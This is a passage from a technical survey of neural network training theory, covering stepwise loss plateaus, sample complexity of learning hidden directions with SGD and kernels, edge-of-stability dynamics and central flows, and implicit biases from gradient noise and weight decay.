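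In linear networks the data do this, because strong modes grow faster than weak ones. In simplified attention layers without the usual nonlinearity, differences between the initial weights do it. We can see why from the equation dv/dt = v², in which a larger v grows disproportionately fast. If two units start at 0.01 and 0.009, the second is still at 0.08 when the first reaches 1. If they start at 0.001 and 0.0009, it is at only 0.009. The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations:

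| Change | Linear fully connected network | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| More units | Little effect | Shorter plateaus |
| All modes equally strong | Only the first plateau remains | Shorter plateaus, but they remain |
| Larger random initial weights | Shorter plateaus | Shorter plateaus |

Steps can also appear when the initial weights are large. When Zhang and colleagues started a linear network from large, low-rank weights, the loss fell exponentially at first and then showed plateaus. If the initial rank was exactly what the task required, the loss fell exponentially with no plateaus. The network still ended with the low-rank weights typical of feature learning, so a smooth loss curve does not prove that training was lazy.

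The account doesn't cover every network. With small weights, tanh neurons line up in one direction early in training, but they don't keep behaving like a single neuron, so there is no reason to expect a second saddle. The analysis of growth rates also applies only to two-layer networks. For deeper networks there are simulations and a conjecture. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that proving saddle-to-saddle dynamics throughout training is still an open problem.

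### How long the first plateau lasts

For deep networks with smooth activations, we do have a result about the first escape. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, considered networks in which the first r layers start at a small scale ε and the remaining layers start at ordinary size. The wait depends on r and hardly at all on the total depth:

| Layers with small initial weights | Escape time grows like | Effect of making ε ten times smaller |
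|---|---|---|
| 1 | A constant | Almost none |
| 2 | log(1/ε) | Adds a fixed amount |
| 3 | 1/ε | Ten times as long |
| 4 | 1/ε² | A hundred times as long |

The escape time is also inversely proportional to Γ, the length of the average of yx over the data. Γ measures how strongly the target correlates with the inputs. Rawal and DeWeese fixed one constant from a single MNIST condition, then predicted escape times for other targets and initial scales on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The predictions also held under SGD.

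Their result implies that a single drop can correspond to several features. When the network has one output and the target combines several features, the parts of the network's output that match these features grow together in fixed proportions during the first escape. This happens because the network is almost linear when its weights are near zero, and a linear function with one output has only one direction to learn. Features whose contributions to Γ point in opposite directions can cancel and prolong the plateau.

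A plateau can also arise when the weights are of ordinary size. In *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026) trained a student network with p hidden neurons and squared activations to imitate a teacher with p* neurons, using each example only once. In N dimensions, random directions are nearly at right angles, so each student neuron starts with an overlap of about 1/√N with each teacher neuron. The student first adjusts the lengths of its weight vectors, which lowers the loss a little. The loss then plateaus while the overlaps grow exponentially.

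The reduction in loss grows like e^(16t/p*), where p* is the number of neurons in the teacher and time t is measured with a learning rate proportional to p, the number in the student. Doubling the number of teacher neurons therefore makes the plateau last about twice as long. Adding student neurons barely shortens it, because each one has to find the teacher's directions separately. For N = 10,000 and a teacher with three neurons, the formula implies that a student with 30 neurons halves its loss only about 5% sooner than a student with three.

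Afterwards the student reaches zero loss at the solution closest to its starting weights. Infinitely many solutions have zero loss, because rotating the hidden neurons among themselves does not change a quadratic network's output. The student recovers the space that the teacher's neurons span but usually not the individual neurons.

### What real networks learn first

Evidence from ordinary training supports a general drift from simple to complex more clearly than a sequence of saddles. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes experiments by Kalimeris and colleagues in which a linear classifier could account for most of what a deep network gained early in training, and the network went beyond that classifier only later.

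Other experiments test which statistics of the data a network uses as it trains. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites work from 2023 by Refinetti and colleagues, who found that image classifiers first rely on the average of each pixel and on how pairs of pixels vary together, and later use more complicated statistics. They found this pattern in convolutional networks and in vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. In 2024 Rende and colleagues reported a similar order in transformers that fill in missing words. They built copies of a text dataset that preserved only interactions among a limited number of words, then tested a transformer on these copies during training. Its error on the copies with simple interactions levelled off while it was still learning more complex ones.

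These results fit the theory, but they don't show that its mechanism is responsible, since a fixed kernel also learns some functions before others. Experiments that change the initial scale or the strength of feature learning give more direct evidence. Rawal and DeWeese cite studies in which convolutional networks and vision transformers showed stepwise loss curves when this was done.

A network can make progress while its loss stays flat. In a parity task, the network must determine whether the number of 1s among certain input bits is odd or even, without being told which bits those are. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) recounts a 2022 study in which the loss on such tasks stayed flat and then fell sharply, while a signal that distinguished the relevant bits grew in the weights throughout. The same paper also mentions recent work that constructed noisy datasets on which transformers fail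 because their preference for simple functions is so strong.

The order also depends on the optimizer. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that a network trained with a simplified version of Muon no longer learns in stages, one direction or one attention head at a time. In the example with four items, b and c grow at the same constant rate in both modes because ideal Muon makes the singular values of each update equal. From tiny weights, the network finishes learning the size mode at about time 1 and the animal–plant mode at about time 2, the reverse of the order under gradient flow.

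## How much data does feature learning save?

A fixed kernel can't learn to ignore irrelevant directions in its input, so it can need far more training examples than a network that learns features needs for the same task. How many examples each needs depends on the target function and on details of the algorithm, such as whether it uses each example once or several times.

### Targets with hidden directions

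The standard test problem is the single-index model. The input x has d independent Gaussian coordinates with mean zero and variance one, and the target depends on a single direction:

y = g(w*·x)

Here w* is an unknown vector of length one and g is the link function. A multi-index model is the same except that the target depends on r directions, with r much smaller than d. Learning features here means finding the hidden directions. According to *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025), about d × r examples contain enough information to find them, but the obvious method, searching all possible directions, takes far too long.

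Suppose d = 100 and g(z) = z³ − 3z. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) proved that a kernel method that treats all directions alike does no better on this target than a constant guess until it has on the order of d³ examples, or a million. The theorem assumes inputs spread evenly over a sphere, which is nearly the same as Gaussian inputs when d is large. It covers the neural tangent kernel of a fully connected network of any depth. The kernel needs so many examples because it can't give more weight to any of the 171,700 cubic terms in 100 variables.

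Real inputs are usually less uniform, which helps the kernel. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020) replaces d with an effective dimension. Suppose the target depends on only 10 of the 100 directions, and the inputs vary ten times as much along these as along the others. The effective dimension is then 10, and the kernel needs on the order of 1,000 examples.

### Finding the direction with SGD

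When we train a single neuron, f(x) = g(w·x), with w kept at length one, the overlap of w with the hidden direction, m = w·w*, starts at about 1/√d for a random w and has to rise to 1. In 100 dimensions, it starts at about 0.1.

How hard this is depends on the link function. We can write g as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which begin z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z and are uncorrelated with one another when z is Gaussian. A component of degree k lowers the expected loss by an amount proportional to mᵏ. At m = 0.1, that is 0.1 for a linear component but only 0.001 for a cubic one. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, call the lowest degree present in g, leaving out the constant, the information exponent. They proved how many examples one-pass SGD needs, up to constant and logarithmic factors:

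| Link function | Information exponent | Examples needed | For d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z³ | 1 | d | 100 |
| z² | 2 | d log d | 460 |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | d² | 10,000 |

The function z³ is easy for SGD to learn because it contains a linear component, 3z, that points SGD in the right direction from the start. Subtracting 3z removes this initial guidance. A typical cubic has a linear component, so one-pass SGD can find the cubic's direction with about d examples, while the kernel still needs about d³ to learn the cubic part.

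We can see where d² comes from with a rough calculation. For z³ − 3z, the useful part of each gradient is about m², while its random part has length about √d. The step size must be small enough for the random parts to average out. With the best step size, and without constants, the overlap after t examples follows

dm/dt = m³/d

In d = 100 dimensions, the overlap takes 3,750 examples to go from 0.1 to 0.2 and only another 1,200 to go from 0.2 to 1. The total is about d²/2.

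Ben Arous and colleagues proved that when the information exponent is 2 or more, SGD uses almost all its data for this initial search. In their simulations with 3,000 inputs and the link z³ − 3z, runs from a random start used most of 90 million examples before reaching a substantial overlap. Runs that started with an overlap of 0.5 converged within 1.5 million.

### Smoothing the loss and reusing examples

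Changing the loss can shorten the search. *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (Damian, Nichani and colleagues, 2023) still uses each example only once, but averages the loss over many directions w + λz, rescaled to length one, where z is a random unit vector perpendicular to w. The best λ is about d^(1/4), or 3.2 for d = 100, so these directions lie far from w.

Before rescaling, the overlap of w + λz with the hidden direction is m + λs, where s is random and s² averages about 1/d. The average of its cube is therefore

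m³ + 3mλ²/d

The second term has a nonzero slope at m = 0. At m = 0.1, this term raises the total slope from 0.03 to 0.33. Rescaling shrinks the signal and the noise equally, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves about elevenfold. The number of examples needed falls to about d^1.5, or 1,000. In simulations with up to 8,192 dimensions and information exponents k of 3, 4 and 5, the number of examples needed grew roughly like d^(k/2), as the theory predicts.

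Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, showed that the ordinary squared loss is enough if SGD reuses its batches. Suppose a neuron σ(w·x) starts at w = 0 and takes two steps on the same example, and consider only the part of the gradient that involves the label. The first step sets w to ησ′(0)yx. The neuron's input on that example, w·x, is now a multiple of y. The second step adds

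η y σ′(ησ′(0)‖x‖²y) x

This multiplies x by a nonlinear function of y, as transforming the labels before training would. A second step on a fresh example would not do this, because the weights would not yet depend on that example's label.

Transforming the labels can restore the missing linear signal. The label y = z³ − 3z has the same sign as z when |z| is above 1.73 and the opposite sign when it is below, and the two contributions to the average of zy cancel. Cubing the labels gives more weight to the largest ones, which come from large |z|, and the average of zy³ is 324. Cubing therefore lowers the information exponent from 3 to 1.

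Lee and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 neurons on this target. After 16,384 steps on a single batch, the network reached a low test error with a number of examples roughly proportional to d. One-pass SGD had not found the direction even when the number of examples was of order d².

| Method for z³ − 3z | What it does | Examples needed | For d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation-invariant kernel | Keeps its features fixed | d³ | 1,000,000 |
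| One-pass SGD | Uses each example once | d² | 10,000 |
| Smoothed one-pass SGD | Averages the loss over distant directions | d^1.5 | 1,000 |
| SGD with reused batches | In effect, transforms the labels | About d | 100 |

The last column shows only how the counts scale. The theorems leave out constants and logarithms, and 100 examples would not be enough in practice.

The comparison is also a little unfair to the kernel, because the one-pass and smoothed results assume that the neuron already uses the correct link function, which the kernel has to learn. With the wrong link function, training can fail. For example, Ben Arous and colleagues note that a linear neuron trained on z² − 1 gets no signal at any overlap with the hidden direction, so it never converges to that direction. The network of Lee and colleagues does learn the link function, but their proof assumes that the first layer is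 trained before the second, with specially chosen activation functions and a set schedule for reusing batches.

If the learner can transform the labels, the information exponent no longer measures difficulty correctly. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines the generative exponent as the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce. It is 1 for z³ − 3z, 2 for even polynomials, and at most 2 for any polynomial. Some non-polynomial functions remain hard, such as z²e^(−z²), which has a generative exponent of 4. The paper's algorithm, which is efficient but isn't SGD, needs about d² examples to learn this function, while the guarantee for SGD with reused batches requires about d³.

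### Staircases and parities

When a target has several hidden directions, learning one can make the next easier to find. Suppose that each of the d inputs is +1 or −1 and the target is

y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The learner isn't told which three inputs matter. For a neuron σ(w·x), the label affects the gradient of weight wⱼ through the average of yσ′(w·x)xⱼ. While the weights are small, σ′ is almost constant, so this average is roughly proportional to the average of yxⱼ, which is 1 for x₁ and 0 for every other input. Therefore w₁ grows first.

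Now σ′(w·x) varies with x₁, and the signal for w₂ includes the average of yx₁x₂, which is also 1. After w₂ has grown, σ′ contains a term in x₁x₂, which gives w₃ a signal in the same way. The network learns the target one term at a time, which is another case of saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

Bruna and Hsu credit Abbe and colleagues with introducing these staircase functions in 2021. In a staircase, each term adds one new input to those in an earlier term. The leap is the largest number of new inputs the learner must find at once. For a certain class of targets with larger leaps, gradient training of a suitable network needs on the order of d^(leap − 1) examples.

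The parity y = x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 3. The average of yxⱼ is zero for every input, and the average of yxᵢxⱼ is zero for every pair of inputs. The first signal for w₁ is proportional to w₂w₃, which is only about 0.01 if the weights start near 0.1. One-pass training therefore needs about d² examples, which fits the long plateaus seen in earlier experiments on parity tasks. The staircase needs only about d examples, despite its longer formula, because its first two terms make the third much easier to learn.

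A fixed kernel gets no such help and has to learn x₁x₂x₃ as one of 161,700 possible products of three inputs.

### What the lower bounds rule out

Some lower bounds on the number of examples are proved only for a restricted class of algorithms, while others cover every efficient algorithm but depend on unproved assumptions.

A correlational statistical query returns the average of y·h(x), for a function h that the learner chooses, with an error of up to τ. The gradient of the expected squared loss depends on the labels only through such averages, so these queries seemed a good model of gradient descent. For an information exponent of 3, a learner that makes a feasible number of queries needs a τ of at most about d^(−3/4), or 0.03 in 100 dimensions. An average over n examples has an error of about 1/√n, which suggests that the learner needs 1,000 examples. This last step is a heuristic, because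 the theorem allows the worst possible errors, while sampling errors are random.

Smoothed SGD matches this bound, and SGD with reused batches beats it. The bound covers only correlational queries, and reusing batches lets SGD use nonlinear functions of y, which are not correlational queries. Lee and colleagues' result disproved a conjecture that SGD on the squared loss needs at least d^(k/2) examples even with reuse, where k is the information exponent. A bound for a class of queries therefore may not be a limit on neural networks.

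General statistical queries allow averages of any function of x and y. For these queries, Damian and colleagues (2024) proved a lower bound of about d^(k/2) examples, where k is now the generative exponent. Some other algorithms can succeed with fewer examples, such as a method for finding short vectors in lattices when the labels contain no noise and the link function is periodic.

To cover all polynomial-time algorithms, the 2024 paper relies on the low-degree conjecture. Under this conjecture, polynomials of degree about log d do as well as any polynomial-time algorithm on noisy problems of this type. The paper also cites a result that, under a cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the direction in one noisy single-index problem, however many examples it is given.

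Unlike the query bounds, both of these results rely on assumptions about computational hardness, and they would lose their support if those assumptions were false.

*A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) finds that for link functions with a symmetry, such as even ones, heavy noise can create a large gap between what the data contain and what efficient algorithms can extract, even when the generative exponent is low. When there are several hidden directions, a similar gap can prevent efficient algorithms from telling the individual features apart.

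### Many features at once

A practical network may need to learn hundreds of features. In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, Nguyen and Barbier (2026) consider a teacher network whose number of hidden neurons k grows in proportion to the input dimension d. They call this extensive width. Each neuron's direction is a feature, and its output weight vᵢ determines its importance. They ask which features the best possible learner, with unlimited computation, could recover from n examples.

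Feature i is recoverable when

(n/d) · vᵢ²/(Δ + ε)

exceeds a threshold that depends on the activation function. Here Δ is the variance of the label noise and ε is the lowest achievable test error. Below the threshold, the best estimate has essentially no overlap with the feature. Above it, the overlap jumps to a substantial value. As the data grow, the features therefore appear one after another, with the most important first. Each new feature also lowers ε, which brings the next one closer to its threshold.

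If the output weights fall like 1/i, the number of recoverable features grows like √(n/d). Quadrupling the data then doubles that number and halves the error. After the learner has recovered all k features, which takes on the order of k²d examples, the error falls faster, like 1/n.

Nguyen and Barbier call the number of recoverable features the effective width, and found it to be a good guide to how large a student network should be. They trained students with Adam on 40,000 examples from a teacher with 200 inputs and 100 hidden neurons. A narrower student did better than one with 100 hidden neurons, because the wider network overfitted in directions it could not learn from so little data.

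With two hidden layers, the best learner recovers nothing until the number of training examples n is on the order of the input dimension d times the width of the first layer. It then recovers the first layer and the most important features of the second together, in a single jump.

These formulas come from a heuristic argument from statistical physics, not a proof. They apply to activation functions with no second-degree Hermite component, such as tanh. Simulations of the ideal learner agreed with the predictions, but the simulations started with the recoverable features already in place. The agreement therefore supports the formulas for the best possible error, but it does not show that a learner could find the features from a random start.

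### Strong features and useful features

In a single-index model, we can tell whether a network has learned a good feature by measuring the feature's overlap with w*. For photographs or text, we don't know the right directions, so researchers usually measure how much the network's features have changed. Göring, London and colleagues object in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) that this measures the strength of feature learning, not the quality of the features.

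The feature-learning gap is the test error of a network's initial neural tangent kernel minus the test error of the trained network. On staircase and multi-index targets, networks began to beat their kernels by orders of magnitude at about 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network did about as well as its kernel until the training set reached roughly 10,000 images.

Göring and colleagues then trained networks on true labels and on shuffled ones. Shuffled labels leave nothing useful to learn, so a measure of feature quality should distinguish between the two cases. They tested measures from three families of theory:

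| What the measure tracks | True labels compared with shuffled labels |
|---|---|
| Change in the neural tangent kernel | No clear difference on CIFAR-10; on staircases, a difference that depended on the output scale |
| How few last-layer features account for 95% of the network's output | No clear difference on either task |
| How much of a hidden dimension each feature occupies | On staircases, a difference in the first layer that faded in deeper layers |

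The staircase result for the kernel is the most informative. With more than about 3,000 examples, the kernel changed more under true labels than under shuffled ones. Multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference but left the test error about the same.

According to the output-scale argument, a large multiplier should push a network towards the lazy regime. But the rescaled network must still have learned useful features, because a truly lazy network would have done as badly as its kernel on this task. Kernel change doesn't distinguish these features from the changes that memorization requires. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using kernel change to score feature quality, but it doesn't show that feature learning is unimportant for generalization.

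The objection applies less to the sample-count theorems, which measure feature quality directly by tracking overlap with the true directions. This is possible only because the theorist chose the target. The feature-learning gap can be measured on real data, but it also includes effects unrelated to features, such as the random starting weights that probably made single fully connected networks perform worse than their kernels on CIFAR-10. A network with good features could therefore have a negative gap because of its random starting weights.

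## How do step size and gradient noise choose among equally good networks?

Gradient flow stops at the first minimum of the loss it reaches. Gradient descent with steps of ordinary size may be unable to stay there, and SGD can keep drifting after it arrives. Both effects select among networks that fit the data equally well, including networks that compute the same function.

### The largest stable curvature

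Suppose the loss depends on a single weight x through L = ½Sx², where S is the curvature. The gradient is Sx, so each step of gradient descent with step size η gives

x ← (1 − ηS)x

If S = 20, each step with a step size of 0.09 multiplies x by −0.8. The weight jumps from one side of the minimum to the other, but the jumps shrink. With a step size of 0.11, each step multiplies x by −1.2, and the jumps grow without limit. The boundary between shrinking and growing jumps is S = 2/η.

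With many weights, the same rule applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, therefore determines whether gradient descent can settle at a minimum.

This already distinguishes between networks that compute the same function. For example, the one-dimensional copying network f(x) = abx is correct whenever ab = 1. With noiseless labels and inputs of variance 1, the loss is ½(ab − 1)², and the sharpness at a correct solution is a² + b².

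| Weights (a, b) | Sharpness | Largest stable step size |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (2, 0.5) | 4.25 | 0.47 |
| (10, 0.1) | 100.01 | 0.02 |

Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 can settle at either of the first two solutions but not at the third.

### Training at the edge of stability

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which computes each gradient from the whole training set, and tracked the sharpness. It tended to rise until it reached the threshold of 2/η, then stayed at that value or just above it.

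In one run, a network with two hidden layers was trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a step size of 0.01, which puts the sharpness threshold at 200. After the sharpness passed 200, the weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, and the oscillations grew until the loss spiked about 215 steps later. The loss kept falling over the long run, though it often rose from one step to the next, whereas on a quadratic loss training would have diverged.

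When Cohen and colleagues cut the step size in another run from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness immediately began to climb again and stopped at the new threshold. So the step size, rather than the task, had been limiting the sharpness. They saw the same behaviour in fully connected and convolutional networks, in a small transformer trained on text, and with momentum, which changes the threshold but not the pattern.

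Avoiding this regime would take many more training steps. For a VGG image classifier on CIFAR-10, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when training approximated gradient flow. Staying below the threshold throughout would therefore require a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, the same network finished training in 329 steps.

Sharpness rises less in wider networks, which fits the theory of lazy training, where the Hessian of an infinitely wide network barely changes. It also rises less in shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, sharpness typically drops at the end of training because the loss curves less as the margins grow. Nobody has yet explained why sharpness rises.

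### Why oscillation lowers the sharpness

The copying network shows how training can escape from a region that is too sharp. Let r = ab − 1 be the error. One step of gradient descent changes the difference between the squared weights by an exact factor:

a² − b² → (a² − b²)(1 − η²r²)

Gradient flow would conserve this difference. With finite steps, the error r changes sign as the weights oscillate, but the change in the difference depends on r², which is always positive, so each step brings the two layers closer to balance. Among correct solutions, more balanced ones have lower sharpness.

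Suppose η = 0.25, so that the threshold is 8, and training starts at (3, 0.34), where the sharpness is about 9.1. The error is 0.02 at first and grows to about 0.86 in size over 17 steps. By then the oscillations have reduced the imbalance considerably, and they begin to die away. Training ends near (2.56, 0.39), where the sharpness is about 6.7.

That is well below 8, whereas neural networks often finish very close to the threshold. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, point out that simple models such as matrix factorization often have this gap. They construct a simple function without the gap and prove why its final sharpness is close to 2/η for starting points in a large region.

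The argument extends to any smooth loss. Suppose that the weights oscillate around a central point w along the sharpest direction u, and that their current displacement is z. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

∇L(w + zu) ≈ ∇L(w) + zS(w)u + ½z²∇S(w)

The second term drives the oscillation. It averages to zero, because z is positive as often as negative. The third term doesn't cancel, because z² is never negative. It points in the direction that increases the sharpness fastest, and gradient descent moves the opposite way. Large oscillations therefore reduce the sharpness, and they shrink once the sharpness falls below 2/η. A quadratic approximation of the loss misses this effect, because a quadratic has the same curvature everywhere.

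### Central flows

The individual oscillations are chaotic, but their average effect is much easier to describe. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, average the expansion over time and obtain a smooth path for the centre of the oscillations:

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

Here σ² is the average of z². To find it, they use the observation that the sharpness stays at 2/η. Only one value of σ² makes the downward push from the oscillations exactly cancel the tendency of the sharpness to rise:

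σ² = −2 ∇S·∇L / ‖∇S‖²

Below the threshold σ² is zero, and the path is ordinary gradient flow. The full version handles any number of eigenvalues at the threshold.

The resulting path, called a central flow, is gradient flow confined to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. A larger step size therefore speeds up training and also shrinks the region that training can enter.

Cohen and colleagues tested these equations on six architectures. A convolutional network, a residual network and a vision transformer classified a subset of CIFAR-10, while a recurrent network, a sequence transformer and Mamba, a more recent sequence model, learned to sort sequences. The actual weights stayed close to the central flow over thousands of steps but moved far from gradient flow. The equations also predicted the size of the oscillations and the smoothed loss curve. In a run with three eigenvalues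 at the threshold, the oscillations looked erratic, but the equations still predicted the average squared oscillation along each of the three directions.

This is unusually strong evidence for a theory of training because it tests numerical predictions, not just trends. Still, the derivation is informal, and the networks were small because the flow takes a lot of computation. The predictions become less accurate as the step size grows. Higher-order terms and large spikes in the loss also cause errors, more often with cross-entropy than with squared loss.

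The approach extends to RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. Oscillations enlarge RMSProp's running average of squared gradients, which makes its steps smaller. Cohen and colleagues ran a version of RMSProp's central flow without the push towards lower curvature. It moved into sharper regions, took smaller steps and reduced the loss more slowly. In plain gradient descent, by contrast, the same push slows training because it cancels part of the gradient.

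All these results are for full-batch training. In the earlier experiments with SGD, the sharpness did not settle at any value predicted from the step size, although larger steps and smaller batches led to lower sharpness.

### The penalty from noisy gradients

We can study the effect of small batches by looking for a modified loss whose gradient flow imitates SGD. Start with the full batch. Let g be the gradient and H the Hessian at the current weights θ. The gradient changes as the weights move, so gradient flow run for a time η arrives at

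θ − ηg + ½η²Hg

up to smaller terms. A step of gradient descent arrives at θ − ηg, without the last term. If we add (η/4)‖∇L‖² to the loss, its gradient, ½ηHg, removes that term from the flow as well. Gradient descent therefore behaves approximately like gradient flow on the loss plus a small penalty on the squared gradient.

For SGD, we can do the same calculation for each batch and average the results:

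F = L + (η/4) E‖∇L_batch‖²

The expected squared batch gradient equals the squared full gradient plus the variance of the single-example gradients divided by the batch size. At a minimum of the loss, the full gradient is zero, so only the variance term remains. Full-batch training therefore does not move along a set of equally good solutions, but SGD drifts towards the ones where its gradients are least noisy.

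This approximation applies to small steps. Cohen and colleagues found that the full-batch penalty improves slightly on gradient flow while training is stable but fails at the edge of stability. The gradient-noise penalty and the central flow therefore describe different regimes, and nobody has yet combined them into a theory of SGD with large steps.

### Learning to copy from noisy labels

Arditi and colleagues tested the gradient-noise penalty on the copying task. In one dimension, each label is y = x + ε, where x and the noise ε both have variance 1. The loss on one example is (y − abx)². When ab = 1, the remaining error is just ε, and the gradients with respect to a and b are −2εbx and −2εax. Their expected squared length is

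4(a² + b²) = 4(a² + 1/a²)

This is 17 at a = 2 and 8 at a = 1. With a step size of 0.01 and one example per batch, the penalty in F falls only from 0.0425 to 0.02 between these points, but it is the only term in F that changes along the curve ab = 1. The penalty therefore explains SGD's slow drift to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), described earlier.

With several input coordinates, the network in the study is

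f(x) = (I + W₂)(I + W₁)x

where I is the identity matrix and represents a skip connection. The obvious way to copy the input is to set W₁ and W₂ to zero. But the network also copies its input if I + W₁ is any invertible matrix and I + W₂ is its inverse.

Suppose the label noise has variance λᵢ in coordinate i. If the first layer multiplies this coordinate by aᵢ, the second must multiply it by 1/aᵢ. Up to a constant, the coordinate then contributes

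aᵢ² + λᵢ/aᵢ²

to the penalty. The first part comes from the second layer's gradient, which is proportional to the signal it receives. The second part comes from the first layer's gradient, which is proportional to the error after it has passed back through the second layer. The sum is smallest when aᵢ is the fourth root of λᵢ.

| Noise variance | First layer multiplies by | Second layer multiplies by |
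|---|---|---|
| 1.9375 | 1.18 | 0.85 |
| 0.0625 | 0.5 | 2 |

The network with these layers computes the same function as one whose weight matrices are both zero. Its layers depend on the label noise, but its output does not.

More generally, the fourth roots are the first layer's singular values. The theory leaves only the rotation of the hidden values undetermined, because the second layer can undo it without changing the penalty. If the noise is equal in all coordinates, the first layer can therefore be any rotation or reflection. Weight decay then selects the solution with zero weights, unless training ends on the branch of solutions that contain a reflection. If the noise is unequal, weight decay moves the singular values towards 1, but they never reach 1.

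The experiments used 16 coordinates, a constant step size and fresh examples at every step. Over five runs without weight decay, the singular values closely followed the fourth-root law. With weight decay, they closely matched the theory's prediction for that case, which lies between the fourth root and 1. With equal noise, all 16 random seeds gave first layers that were nearly rotations or reflections. Arditi and colleagues also tried nine combinations of step size and batch size, with ten runs each. The predicted matrix of inner products between the first layer's columns had an average relative error of 0.5% to 4.8%, compared with 58.5% when assuming zero weights.

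The theory predicts that in deeper networks, the unequal noise affects only the first and last layers, while the layers in between multiply every direction by the same amount. Networks with three, four and five layers matched this prediction.

### Same functions, different parameters

The outcome changes if we write each weight matrix as a product, W = AB, with square matrices A and B. The network can still represent the same functions, but the gradient for each factor now contains the other. When both factors are zero, their gradients are zero on every example, however noisy its label. The penalty is then zero, its lowest possible value, so SGD should drive the residual weights W₁ and W₂ to zero without any weight decay.

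Arditi and colleagues started both versions from the same nonzero residual weights and trained them for 800,000 steps, with six runs in each setting. They also trained versions with a ReLU in each block. The table shows the size of the residual weights' contribution at the end of training, relative to the input and summed over the two blocks.

| Network | Label noise | Single matrix W | Product AB |
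|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Equal | 0.91 | 0.0016 |
| Linear | Unequal | 1.20 | 0.0016 |
| ReLU | Equal | 0.87 | 0.0028 |
| ReLU | Unequal | 0.80 | 0.0030 |

All the networks learned to copy their input to within 1%, but a seemingly trivial change determined whether the residual weights had any effect. The theory covers only linear networks, so the result for ReLU networks has only been observed, not explained.

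The theory also fails in some linear cases. The inputs in the experiments above varied equally in all directions, but Arditi and colleagues also tried two-dimensional inputs that varied more along one axis than the other. The prediction worked well when the axes of the inputs lined up with those of the noise. When the two sets of axes were at 45 degrees, so that the covariance matrices did not commute, the learned layers differed noticeably from the prediction. The discrepancy grew as the variances became more unequal. Smaller step sizes did not remove it, which suggests that the small-step approximation is not the only source of error in the theory.

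If one coordinate has no noise, the penalty has no minimum, because it keeps falling as aᵢ approaches zero and the second layer's multiplier grows without bound to compensate. In the experiments, the first layer kept shrinking that coordinate and the second kept amplifying it.

Even where the predictions succeed, there is no proof that SGD converges to the solutions with the smallest penalty. The study also leaves out momentum, Adam, changing learning rates and finite datasets. When a network fits a finite dataset perfectly, every example's gradient is zero under the squared loss, so the noise vanishes at the end of training and this penalty can't distinguish among the perfect fits.

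### Width collapse

Noise can also reduce the number of distinct neurons. Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, trained a two-layer ReLU network with 1,000 hidden neurons on nine examples with two input coordinates, using SGD with weight decay for two million steps. The neurons whose weights did not shrink almost to zero ended up in a few groups. Within each group, the neurons' input weights and biases pointed in the same direction to within 0.045 degrees. Neurons that share a direction act as a single neuron, so the trained network was effectively much narrower.

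The theorem behind this is about noisy SGD, a somewhat different procedure that also adds a small random number to each weight at every step. In an infinitely wide network, the added noise and weight decay make the distribution of the neurons' weights converge to the same limit from almost any reasonable starting distribution. Liang and colleagues studied this limit as the added noise tends to zero.

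The proof uses the fact that a ReLU neuron is linear as long as the set of training examples that activate it stays the same. For each such set, the final errors on those examples determine a single best direction for the neuron's input weights and bias. So at most one direction remains for each set, and none remains for neurons that no example activates. If a hyperplane can split the training inputs into two groups in P ways, counting the case where one group is empty, at most 2P − 1 directions remain. For nine points in general position in a plane, P is 37, so at most 73 directions remain, however wide the network is.

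In the student–teacher experiments described earlier, neurons clustered around a few directions only when the output scale was small. Here the initialization hardly matters, because the added noise eventually erases its effect. Any positive weight decay gives the same bound, but stronger decay makes the learned function flatter.

We can't attribute the collapse to gradient noise alone. The proof relies on weight decay and on the added noise, which the experiment with nine examples left out. It doesn't depend on how SGD samples its batches. The theorem also assumes that the distribution of weights converges as the added noise vanishes, which nobody has proved in general. It covers only two-layer networks, and its bound grows quickly with the number of examples, reaching about a million for 1,000 points in a plane. Liang and colleagues note that this bound is too weak to guarantee good generalization,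 and their experiments suggest that it could be tightened.

### Do flat minima generalize better?

SGD does not always find flat minima, where small changes in the weights barely affect the loss, and flat minima do not always generalize well. A popular explanation of why networks generalize assumes both. The argument for the second assumption is that if the loss on new data is a slightly shifted version of the training loss, a flat minimum should still be nearly optimal.

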